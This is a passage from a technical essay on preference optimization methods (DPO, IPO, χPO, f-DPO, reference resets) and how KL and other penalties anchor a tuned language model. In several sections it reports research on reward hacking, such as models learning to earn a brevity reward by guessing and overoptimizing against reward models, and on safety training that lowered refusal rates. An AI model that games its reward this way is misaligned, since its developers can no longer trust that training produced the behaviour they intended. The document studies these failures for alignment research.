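The reference appears only inside Δ, where, as Cha and Cho point out, it adds a fixed offset for each pair. It therefore changes how strongly a pair pushes on the weights but not the direction. As *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) emphasizes, β both scales the whole update and determines how soon the push fades as Δ grows. A β reported for DPO is therefore more than a penalty per nat of KL divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes β as something developers tune for stability and strength of alignment.

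### What the comparisons leave free

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair, whereas a KL penalty depends on the probability of every answer the model might give. In the example, dividing both tuned probabilities by ten lowers "No" to 0.05 and "Yes, certainly" to 0.02, leaving 0.93 for "Yes, perhaps", which no labeler has judged. Δ and the loss stay the same, but the divergence from the reference rises from 0.58 to 0.95 nats. If the reference gave the unjudged answer only once in a billion times, moving nearly all the probability to it would raise the divergence to about 20 nats without changing the loss.

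Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are finite, but this result assumes an ideal dataset. For their own related loss, they prove that the solution is unique if the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give. If there are three possible answers and the comparisons cover only two, infinitely many models fit equally well. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the solution a model reaches depends on its starting weights and on how the network generalizes.

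### When one answer always wins

The anchor can fail even for the pairs in the data. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them, and the optimal policy never gives the losing answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this is true at every β.

Small datasets often make uncertain preferences look certain. Suppose people prefer one answer to its rival 80 percent of the time. If three people compare the two, all three will choose that answer 51 percent of the time, and the preference will look certain. With one label per pair, every preference does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

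To fix this, they propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss, which keeps falling as Δ grows, with a squared error around a fixed target. The loss for a pair is proportional to (Δ − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the penalty coefficient. The table compares the two losses for a pair with a single label, with both penalty coefficients set to 0.1.

| Δ (nats) | Change in odds | DPO loss | σ(−βΔ), the strength of DPO's push | IPO squared error |
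|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 25 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 625 |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

IPO shrinks the gap if it exceeds 5 nats, while DPO keeps widening it, though more and more weakly. IPO also, in effect, restores the cap on changes in odds. Its underlying reward is an answer's average win rate against the other sampled answers, which lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum can't change any odds by more than a factor of exp(1/τ).

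Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO gave it nearly all the probability at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. But they trained a model with three parameters for 18,000 steps. A language model shares its weights across thousands of prompts, so comparisons that disagree on similar prompts can limit the gap, much as disagreement among labelers would. DPO's gradient also shrinks quickly as the gap grows. If plain gradient descent acted directly on one pair's gap, raising βΔ from 3 to 6 would take about 18 times as much training as raising it from 0 to 3. A short run may therefore end long before the anchor fails in this way.

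### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and ask which answers gain the lost probability.

In a simple experiment, researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

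The way a network scores words explains this. Each word has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the network's internal state. DPO pushes the internal state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. For example, suppose the vectors had two coordinates, for negativity and emphasis, with the preferred word "No" at (1, 0), the rejected word "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The push would be along (−0.5, −1), which would change the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" would gain on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" would gain on both. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training changes them too, but what the two answers share can still cancel in the subtraction whenever they have much in common.

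This affected safety training when Razin and colleagues tried to make two assistant models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts, so most comparisons only ranked one refusal above another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

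The change in Llama could take as little as 0.37 nats of KL divergence by the event bound, so an ordinary KL limit might not have prevented it. Reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing would probably have prevented it by sampling the harmful answers and giving them low scores. In DPO, an answer that becomes likely during training gets no score unless it was already in the data. Sampling the comparisons from the starting model did not solve this, because nobody collected new comparisons as the model changed.

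Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would cause the most displacement by measuring how similar the network's internal representations of the two answers were. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. IPO gave similar results to DPO in their tests, which makes sense because IPO constrains the same gaps and leaves the model equally free outside the data.

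Displacement isn't always a problem. Razin and colleagues suspect that it is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. If the reference has already been through supervised training on the preferred answers, some decline in their likelihood is expected whenever the tuned model moves away from the reference, because the average log ratio on those answers is roughly −KL(reference || tuned), which can't be positive. However, *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply lowers the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers on test data as well as training data, and describes this as a possible threat to generalization.

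### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the broadest picture of how far these methods move a model. In its experiments, quality followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as divergence grew. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They combined each size with seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which reaches zero once βΔ reaches 1. GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 held-out posts.

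β did influence the result. With all three losses, the divergence at the end of training clearly depended on β, so the anchor is not just a formality. But it did not hold the models at a fixed distance. Divergence rose almost continuously during the single pass over the data, and with weak regularization the models usually produced their best summaries after the first quarter of it. Quality then declined as the divergence kept growing.

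IPO ended at lower divergences than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed almost no overoptimization. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but the limitless growth on individual pairs that they describe is unlikely to be the whole problem. SLiC stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the gap is large enough, yet it performed much like DPO.

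The smallest model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that in reinforcement learning, the size of the tuned model hardly mattered, while a larger reward model helped a lot. The two results are consistent because in DPO the language model is also the reward model.

Developers can't easily tell from the training statistics when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the researchers found little or no relationship between the quality of the summaries and either the loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers. They attribute this to the fact that many different solutions fit the comparisons equally well. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, a small network moved much of its probability onto a few sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. Repeated DPO runs also gave noisy and differing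 results, as one would expect with so many possible solutions.

### DPO and reinforcement learning at equal divergence

In an early comparison of DPO and PPO, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and measured reward and divergence for whole sequences throughout training. They set target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

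The result shows that DPO can achieve high reward for a given divergence on a narrow task with plenty of relevant comparisons. It is weaker evidence about whether DPO keeps an anchor. PPO with the true reward directly optimized the trade-off that the researchers measured, so its lower scores suggest that it fell short of its optimum in these runs. The comparison also uses average sentiment, and a model could score well on average while shifting probability to strange answers on a few prompts.

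### Changing the reference or its strength

As in RLHF, a large β lets the reference model's odds outweigh the labelers' preference at the optimum, and a small β does the opposite. The reference also affects how strongly training pushes the model on each pair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the gap relative to the reference, which DPO optimizes, from the absolute gap, which matters when the model writes. Suppose the tuned model currently favors the rejected answer by 5 nats and β is 0.1. If the reference was neutral, the push has a weight of 0.62. If the reference favored the rejected answer by 20 nats, the weight is only 0.18, because the model has already moved 15 nats toward the preferred answer. The weaker push is welcome if the goal is to stay close to the reference, but it may be a defect if the goal is to learn the preference.

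Developers also have to choose a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that generated the answers. If that model isn't available, they fine-tune one on the preferred answers and use it instead. The anchor then depends on the preference data too, and is further from pretraining than you would expect from the formula.

The choice of which answers people compare can affect the trained model as much as the reference does. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects using the exact solution for IPO. An answer's win rate depends on its rivals. If stronger rivals lower one answer's win rate from 90 to 50 percent and leave another's unchanged, the model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second fall by a factor of 55 at a τ of 0.1, with no change to the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes giving each pair its own β, based on what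 the comparison is about and how reliable it is, so a single β would no longer describe how strongly the reference constrains the model.

### Losses with no reference

Some methods drop the reference model from the loss, which also saves the computation of running it. SimPO (simple preference optimization) compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the model to make the preferred answer's average higher by a set margin. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers with a term that raises their odds relative to those of rejected answers.

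In SimPO, the starting model affects the outcome only by setting where training begins. Two models with the same probabilities have the same loss, however far each has moved from its starting point. Each pair's effect on training still shrinks as the gap between its two answers grows, as in DPO, but this limits that gap and not the distance from the starting model. The analysis by Razin and colleagues extends to SimPO, so SimPO can also move probability to answers outside the data. They leave open whether ORPO has the same problem.

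ORPO's supervised term is a different kind of anchor, because it keeps the probability of the preferred answers from falling. But the model being trained may not have written those answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, several different language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 chose between them. Training on such data pulls the model toward other models' writing, so it is hard to describe the result as a selection from the model's own behavior.

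When the loss doesn't include a reference model, the learning rate and the number of updates largely determine how far a model moves, and they matter for DPO too. The Pythia runs made only about 720 updates each, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Most of the models were still moving away from the reference when training ended, so more updates would probably have taken them further. All the runs used the same learning rate, so the results don't separate its effect from that of β.

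A small learning rate is a crude substitute for a penalty because it slows useful and harmful changes alike. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons with DPO or IPO lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. Its own method kept those scores steady by adding an explicit KL term that doesn't require sampling from the model during training. Although the paper was testing its own method, the KL term plausibly helps because the loss on preference pairs barely constrains the model's behavior elsewhere. Other methods keep the direct approach but replace the KL divergence in the derivation. f-DPO does this, as does *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which uses a chi-squared divergence.

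## Whether a different divergence would change the limit

Developers can replace the KL divergence in two places, which writers often confuse. The first is the penalty, which determines the target distribution that training aims for. The second is the measure of how far the network is from that target, which matters when the network can't match it exactly. With the usual penalty, one calculation covers both, because maximizing reward minus β times KL(tuned || reference) is the same as minimizing KL(tuned || target). With other divergences, the penalty and the measure are separate choices.

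### The optimum for a general penalty

Most of the alternatives are f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, and average over the reference model's answers:

D_f(π, ρ) = Σ_y ρ(y) f( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, solve the penalized objective for any such divergence. Set the derivative of reward minus β·D_f with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one. This gives

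r(y) − β f′( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − λ = 0

so π(y) = ρ(y) · g( (r(y) − λ) / β ), where g is the inverse of f′. If g comes out negative, the optimum gives that answer a probability of zero.

The table applies the formula with β = 0.1, where u is the ratio π(y)/ρ(y). The fourth column covers the earlier one-in-10,000 behavior, which earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The last column covers a behavior that the reference model shows 1 percent of the time, which earns 0 while everything else earns 1.

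| Penalty | f(u) | Optimal ratio u | Rewarded behavior, from 0.0001 | Unrewarded behavior, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(tuned \|\| reference) | u ln u | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) | 0.69 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KL(reference \|\| tuned) | −ln u | β / (λ − r) | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 0.0011 | 0 |

The second and third rows are easy to check. For KL(reference || tuned), λ has to be 1.0000111. The behavior's probability is then 0.0001 × 0.1 / 0.0000111, or 0.90, and everything else shares 0.9999 × 0.1 / 1.0000111, or 0.10. For chi-squared, λ is the reference model's average reward, 0.0001, so the behavior becomes 1 + 0.9999/0.1, or about 11, times as likely. (Wang and colleagues define chi-squared without the factor of ½, which would give 0.0006.)

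### What each penalty makes expensive

The divergences have different scales, so a β of 0.1 is stricter in some of the three rows than in others. For a fairer comparison, this table gives the smallest divergence at which a tuned model can show a behavior half the time.

| Probability under the reference | KL(tuned \|\| reference) | KL(reference \|\| tuned) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 12 |
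| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.69 | 1,250 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 0.69 | 1.25 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 22.3 | 0.69 | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ |

Making the behavior ten times rarer adds 1.15 nats to the usual KL and multiplies chi-squared by ten. It adds almost nothing to KL(reference || tuned), which averages over the reference model's answers and so gives little weight to answers the reference almost never produces. With a reward gap of 1 and a β below 1, the optimal model under this penalty shows a very rare behavior with probability 1 − β, however rare it was in the reference model. This penalty would even allow behavior with zero probability under the reference, which the other two penalties rule out.

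KL(reference || tuned) prevents the model from dropping any answer completely. With rewards from 0 to 1, no answer's probability can fall below β/(1 + β) of its original value, or about an eleventh at a β of 0.1. That would keep a model's answers varied, but it would be a drawback in safety training, where an unwanted behavior that appeared in 1 answer in 100 could not be made rarer than 1 in 1,100. Chi-squared lets the model drop a behavior entirely, but it never lets an answer become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely.

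At a β of 0.1 that factor is 11, close to the limit of 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer. As with a quantilizer, this means expected harm can be at most 11 times the reference model's. It also keeps the optimum's KL divergence from the reference within ln 11, or 2.4 nats. Stiennon and colleagues measured 14 nats for their larger summarizer, and with rewards from 0 to 1, a chi-squared penalty would allow that much only if β were below about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

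### How the two KL directions register an invention

Li and colleagues analyze the same asymmetry in their work on reward hacking, using a tuned model that behaves like the reference most of the time and does something new in a fraction ε of its answers. KL(reference || tuned) can't exceed −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.05 nats when ε is 5 percent, no matter how strange the new behavior is. KL(tuned || reference) keeps growing as the behavior becomes less likely under the reference. With ε still at 5 percent, the event bound shows that it is at least 0.84 nats if the reference produces the behavior once in a billion answers, and at least 2.1 nats if the probability is 10⁻²⁰.

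An example with bell curves shows how the two directions of KL differ. When a model moves 5 percent of its probability to a new peak six standard deviations away, KL(reference || tuned) is 0.05 and KL(tuned || reference) is 0.70. When the reference has two peaks and the tuned model abandons one, KL(reference || tuned) is 8.31 and KL(tuned || reference) is 0.69. KL(reference || tuned) is therefore more sensitive to forgetting, and KL(tuned || reference) is more sensitive to outputs the reference rarely produced. This fits the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL(reference || tuned) was the best predictor of forgetting.

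Li and colleagues then measured both directions in language models that they had trained for 300 steps on a single reward, either for correct answers to math problems or for short answers. Models learned to earn the short-answer reward by giving only a guess. The figures are in nats per token.

| Model | Direction | Trained for brevity | Trained for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | KL(tuned \|\| reference) | 3.47 | 0.29 |
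| Qwen3-1.7B | KL(reference \|\| tuned) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | KL(tuned \|\| reference) | 4.18 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | KL(reference \|\| tuned) | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Of the two directions of KL divergence, only KL(tuned || reference) identified the model that had learned to guess. On programming tasks, both directions distinguished the two kinds of training, though KL(reference || tuned) did so less clearly.

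Dividing by length partly explains this order. Li and colleagues note that a model trained for brevity may write nine tokens where one trained for correctness writes hundreds. If the answers are nine and 300 tokens long, the per-token figures for Qwen3-1.7B come to about 31 nats per answer for brevity and 87 for correctness, which reverses the order. Cohen and colleagues recommended watching the total, but by that measure the model trained for correctness would look more suspicious.

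The direction may matter in practice because GRPO's usual penalty has, on average, the gradient of KL(reference || tuned) at each token. Such a penalty should do little to discourage an unprecedented trick. Li and colleagues tried the standard GRPO penalty while training Qwen3-1.7B on the sum of the two rewards. With β at 0.01, every answer was short and 13.5 percent were correct, compared with 31 percent after training on correctness alone. With β at 1, the model learned almost nothing. These two results don't show that the direction caused the failure, because the usual KL would also have permitted the trick at a β of 0.01.

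### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward, and that chi-squared is the natural replacement. The reason, which also underlies the bound by Tang and colleagues, is that chi-squared limits how much a reward model's errors can grow on the tuned model's answers. In the earlier example of a worthless behavior that the reward model overrates, the error grew by a factor of 69 with the KL penalty, but would grow by a factor of only 1.005 with a chi-squared penalty at the same β.

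Chi-squared also blocks the catastrophic Goodhart construction when the reward has finite variance under the reference. It limits the gain in average reward to the standard deviation of the reward under the reference times √(2·D), where D is the divergence, so the gain vanishes as the divergence does. In the first row of the earlier heavy-tail table, the tuned model has a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 50 million. The bound gives no protection when the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, for example if the chance of a reward above t falls only as 1/t^1.5.

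The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/ρ) for each answer in the loss with π/ρ + ln(π/ρ). The first term comes from chi-squared and the second from KL. Chi-squared alone would not work because it can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover that answer's reward from the model. Adding the KL term keeps every probability positive. The resulting optimum limits how far probabilities can rise roughly as chi-squared does, and how far they can fall roughly as KL does. It gives the one-in-10,000 behavior a probability of about 0.0009.

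The extra term makes the loss change much faster as an answer becomes more likely. In the earlier comparison between "No" and "Yes, certainly", the tuned model's shift is a gap of 2.7 under DPO and 7.4 under χPO, so a χPO model needs to move less to fit the same preference. χPO also clips the gap at twice the largest possible reward, so a pair stops changing the model once its gap reaches that limit.

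The main theorem compares the trained model π̂ with any other policy π′. With high probability,

reward(π′) − reward(π̂) ≤ constant × √( C(π′) · log(number of candidate models) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons and C(π′) is the average of π′(y)/ρ(y) over answers from π′. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives half the time has a C of 2. One that always shows the one-in-10,000 behavior has a C of 10,000, so matching it takes about 5,000 times as much data. χPO is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy among all the candidates.

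In a small example from the paper, the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.005. One is excellent, worth 1, and the other is worthless, like the remaining 49 percent of answers. With about 100 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, and β is 0.1, the optimum for DPO gives the worthless rare answer 60 percent of the time and has a true average reward of 0.20. For χPO, the figures are 3 percent and 0.47.

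DPO also makes both of the answers in the data less likely, much like the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed. Raising its β to 0.2 increases the average reward considerably, to 0.42, but the model then gives more of the common worthless answers. The paper proves that no β fixes DPO in a harder version of the example.

The theorem applies only if the network can represent the optimum and human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. The paper proves that no method can offer this kind of guarantee when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. Its experiments compare χPO with DPO on one task, summarizing Reddit posts, so the case for the method rests mostly on theory.

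### Trading reward for diversity in f-DPO

Wang and colleagues had already extended DPO to other divergences with f-DPO, which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with f′(π/ρ). This works if f′ has an inverse and is undefined at zero, which guarantees that the optimum gives every answer some probability. Forward and reverse KL meet these conditions, but total variation distance and chi-squared don't, which is why χPO combines chi-squared with KL.

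Most of the divergences that f-DPO adds constrain rare behavior less than the usual KL does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, can't exceed 1.39 in f-DPO's version. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is therefore at most 0.14 units of reward, however much the model changes, and the optimal model shows the one-in-10,000 behavior 99.995 percent of the time. The α-divergences that lie between the two KL directions are also bounded. With the one halfway between them, the optimal model shows the behavior 96 percent of the time.

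Wang and colleagues wanted more varied output. They report that f-DPO lets developers trade reward against diversity by choosing the divergence, and that it earns more reward for a given divergence than PPO-based methods. They also prove that the difference in calibration error between two models is limited by the divergence between them. (A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies.)

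The f-DPO paper's explanation for the gain in diversity is less convincing. It attributes the loss of variety to the tendency of KL(tuned || reference) to settle on one peak of a distribution, but that tendency concerns how a limited network fits a fixed target, and f-DPO changes the target. A KL(reference || tuned) penalty could still preserve variety, because it keeps every answer's probability above a minimum, and it would do so even for a network of unlimited capacity.

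### Fitting a network that can't match the target

A network that can't represent the target exactly does tend to settle on one peak. Suppose the target gives "Yes, always" and "No, never" a probability of 0.49 each, and the muddled answers "Yes, never" and "No, always" 0.01 each. If the network has to choose the two words independently, it can't produce both sensible answers without also producing the muddled ones. It might choose each word evenly, or it might choose "Yes" and "always" 98 percent of the time each.

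| | Words chosen evenly | Nearly always "Yes, always" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of muddled answers | 50% | 4% |
| KL(network \|\| target) | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| KL(target \|\| network) | 0.60 | 3.14 |

KL(network || target) is called mode-seeking because it favors the model that picks one peak. It penalizes muddled answers heavily and adds little penalty when the model leaves out "No, never". KL(target || network) is mass-covering, since it penalizes leaving out half of the target far more than it penalizes muddled answers.

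Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimizes the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence. Khalifa and colleagues used the other direction to train models toward targets they had defined directly. Go and colleagues (2023) later extended that approach to f-divergences in general. Wang and colleagues point out that the extended method still requires someone to specify the target and estimate its normalizing constant.

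Dymetman shows how the choice of divergence matters in his three-token model, which can't represent the filtered model. When β was small, training with the usual penalty ended at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, though the same network could have reached 0.37. KL(filtered || network) ended at 6.3, though 1.0 was possible. But the network that reached 1.0 gave valid answers only 39 percent of the time, so a developer who cares about correctness might reasonably prefer the collapsed network that the usual penalty produced.

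Another of his examples has five possible answers, three of them valid. Model A keeps the filtered model's proportions among the valid answers exactly but gives invalid answers 7 percent of the time. Model B gives invalid answers only 2 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single valid answer, which has 36 percent in the filtered model. With the usual penalty, B scores better than A in training once β falls below about 0.06. By KL(filtered || network), A is much closer to the filtered model, with a divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.91 for B.

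Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), including Dymetman, train toward the filtered model using α-divergences, which range between the two directions of KL. Dymetman says they split the divergence into a penalty for invalid answers (leakage) and a measure of how well the valid answers keep their proportions. On their scale, the leakage penalty dominates when α is near 1. In the five-answer example, an α of 0.5 gives A a divergence of 0.14 and B one of 0.76, while an α of 0.95 gives 1.40 and 1.03. The preference switches from A to B at an α of about 0.92, so developers can adjust α to control how much validity they give up for coverage.

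Fitting the target more closely helps only if the target itself is desirable. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is usually already concentrated, in which case a mass-covering method will reproduce that concentration. The same applies when the target is the filtered model, which keeps the reference model's odds among valid answers.

### What the reference model still decides

Changing the penalty doesn't remove those odds either. In the general formula, the ratio π(y)/ρ(y) depends only on the answer's reward, so the probabilities of two answers with the same reward change by the same factor. Their relative odds stay the same under KL in either direction, Jensen–Shannon or the mixture in χPO. Under pure chi-squared, both probabilities may fall to zero. If honest and feigned helpfulness earn identical rewards on every prompt, training with any penalty in the table at the start of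 this section can't make one more likely relative to the other.

The choice of divergence matters a lot once the rewards differ. If the reference model makes one disposition 999 times as likely as another, training makes them equally likely only when the rarer one's reward is higher by 6.9β under the usual KL, 2β under KL(reference || tuned) or 500β under chi-squared. At a β of 0.1, those reward gaps are 0.69, 0.2 and 50, and the last is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. A chi-squared penalty would make the claim that training only selects among existing dispositions much closer to true. With KL(reference || tuned), the reference model's odds would hardly matter unless the rewards were nearly equal.

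Total variation distance is an exception to the rule about equal rewards. As a penalty, it subtracts β from the objective for each unit of probability moved, regardless of which answers receive it. When the best answers' rewards exceed all others by more than β, the optimum moves all the probability to the best answers, but the objective has the same value however the moved probability is divided among them. The reference model's odds therefore no longer determine the division, which depends instead on the network's starting weights and randomness in training.

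Training may also fail to find any of these optima. KL(reference || tuned) penalizes rare behavior so loosely that on-policy sampling would become the main limit on what training could add.

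## What happens when the anchor is weakened, moved or removed

When β is zero, the training objective is just the expected reward and no longer refers to the starting model. Dymetman notes that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting. Many developers of reasoning models now train without the penalty, while others keep it but let its reference model change during training. Their results help show how much the fixed anchor limited changes to the model.

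### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

*DAPO* left out the KL penalty because training a model for long reasoning can move it far from its starting point, which leaves little reason to penalize distance. Its developers, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started with the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which scored close to zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. By the end of training, the model scored 50 percent.

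DAPO also replaces two functions of the penalty. To prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, it replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. To keep answers varied, it raises the upper margin of PPO's clipping from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. With a 20 percent margin, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round of sampling, while a token at 0.9 meets no effective limit. Growing by the maximum each round, a token would take 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to one half with the 20 percent margin and 16 rounds with the 28 percent margin.

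*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability. The same algorithm can be used with or without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues do both with Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced to correct a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer.

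### Keeping a very small penalty

NVIDIA's researchers defend the KL penalty in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They think the case for removing it applies mainly to base models. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason at length. When they trained it without a penalty, its entropy fell sharply early on. A penalty with a β of 0.0001 reduced the fall, as did DAPO's wider clipping margin, and their final recipe used both.

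A β of 0.0001 hardly limits how far a model can move, since 1,000 nats of divergence would add a penalty of only 0.1. Yet the researchers observed that the KL term could come to dominate the training loss. Their K3 estimator may be partly responsible, because it becomes enormous when the tuned model samples a token to which it gives a far lower probability than the reference does. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the reference gives it one half, sampling it once adds about 500,000 to the estimate, or 50 after multiplying by β. Such tokens are likely to appear over a long run.

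### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA's remedy was the reference reset, which replaces the frozen reference with a recent copy of the model in training. The measured divergence drops to zero, then grows again as the model moves away from the new reference. The researchers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and they cleared the optimizer's internal state at the same time. When they extended their first run without a reset, programming scores dropped sharply, and after a reset, validation scores improved again. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data or a penalty for answers that never ended, so the full sequence of eight runs doesn't isolate the effect of resetting.

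In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in languages such as Japanese and Thai instead of English. The initial KL constraint slowed the switch, so they reset the reference model whenever the KL loss passed 0.2. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a moving reference while training models to reason more briefly, and describe this as standard practice in policy gradient methods.

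In theory, a moving reference sets no fixed limit. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, the rounds add up as idealized PPO steps do. Ackermann and colleagues point out that k rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a coefficient of β/k. For the one-in-10,000 behavior, each round at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 22,026. The first round raises the probability to 0.69 and the second raises it to 0.99998, as a single run at 0.05 would. Five rounds would raise the probability of the 20-choice pattern from 10⁻²⁰ to 98 percent, although in practice no run would ever sample it.

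The penalty also no longer measures how far the model has moved from the original. The divergence in the second round is only 0.37 nats, because that round's reference model already shows the behavior 69 percent of the time, but the divergence from the original model is 9.2 nats. To measure the total, developers have to keep the original model and compare against it.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyzes the same sequence of rounds and finds that resetting the reference doesn't change the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. Moving the anchor therefore removes the cap on changes in odds, but it doesn't weaken the argument from ambiguity, which is that training can't select between two dispositions that earn the same reward.

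### Moving the anchor part of the way

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, the effective reference is a blend of the original model ρ and the current model π_t, proportional to ρ(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α). An α of 1 gives the ordinary fixed anchor, and an α of 0 resets the reference to the current model every round.

Any α above zero restores a limit. If every round reaches its optimum, the log odds between two answers whose rewards differ by d approach

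original log odds + d / (αβ)

Repeated rounds approach the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of αβ. With α at one half and β at 0.1, the probability of the one-in-10,000 behavior rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.997 after two, then approaches 0.99998. Developers can therefore let the anchor move and still predict where the exact optimum will settle.

### Why resets can beat a lower β

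If resets only had the same effect as a lower β, developers could lower β instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than that on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The table shows the percentage of posts for which each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
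|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

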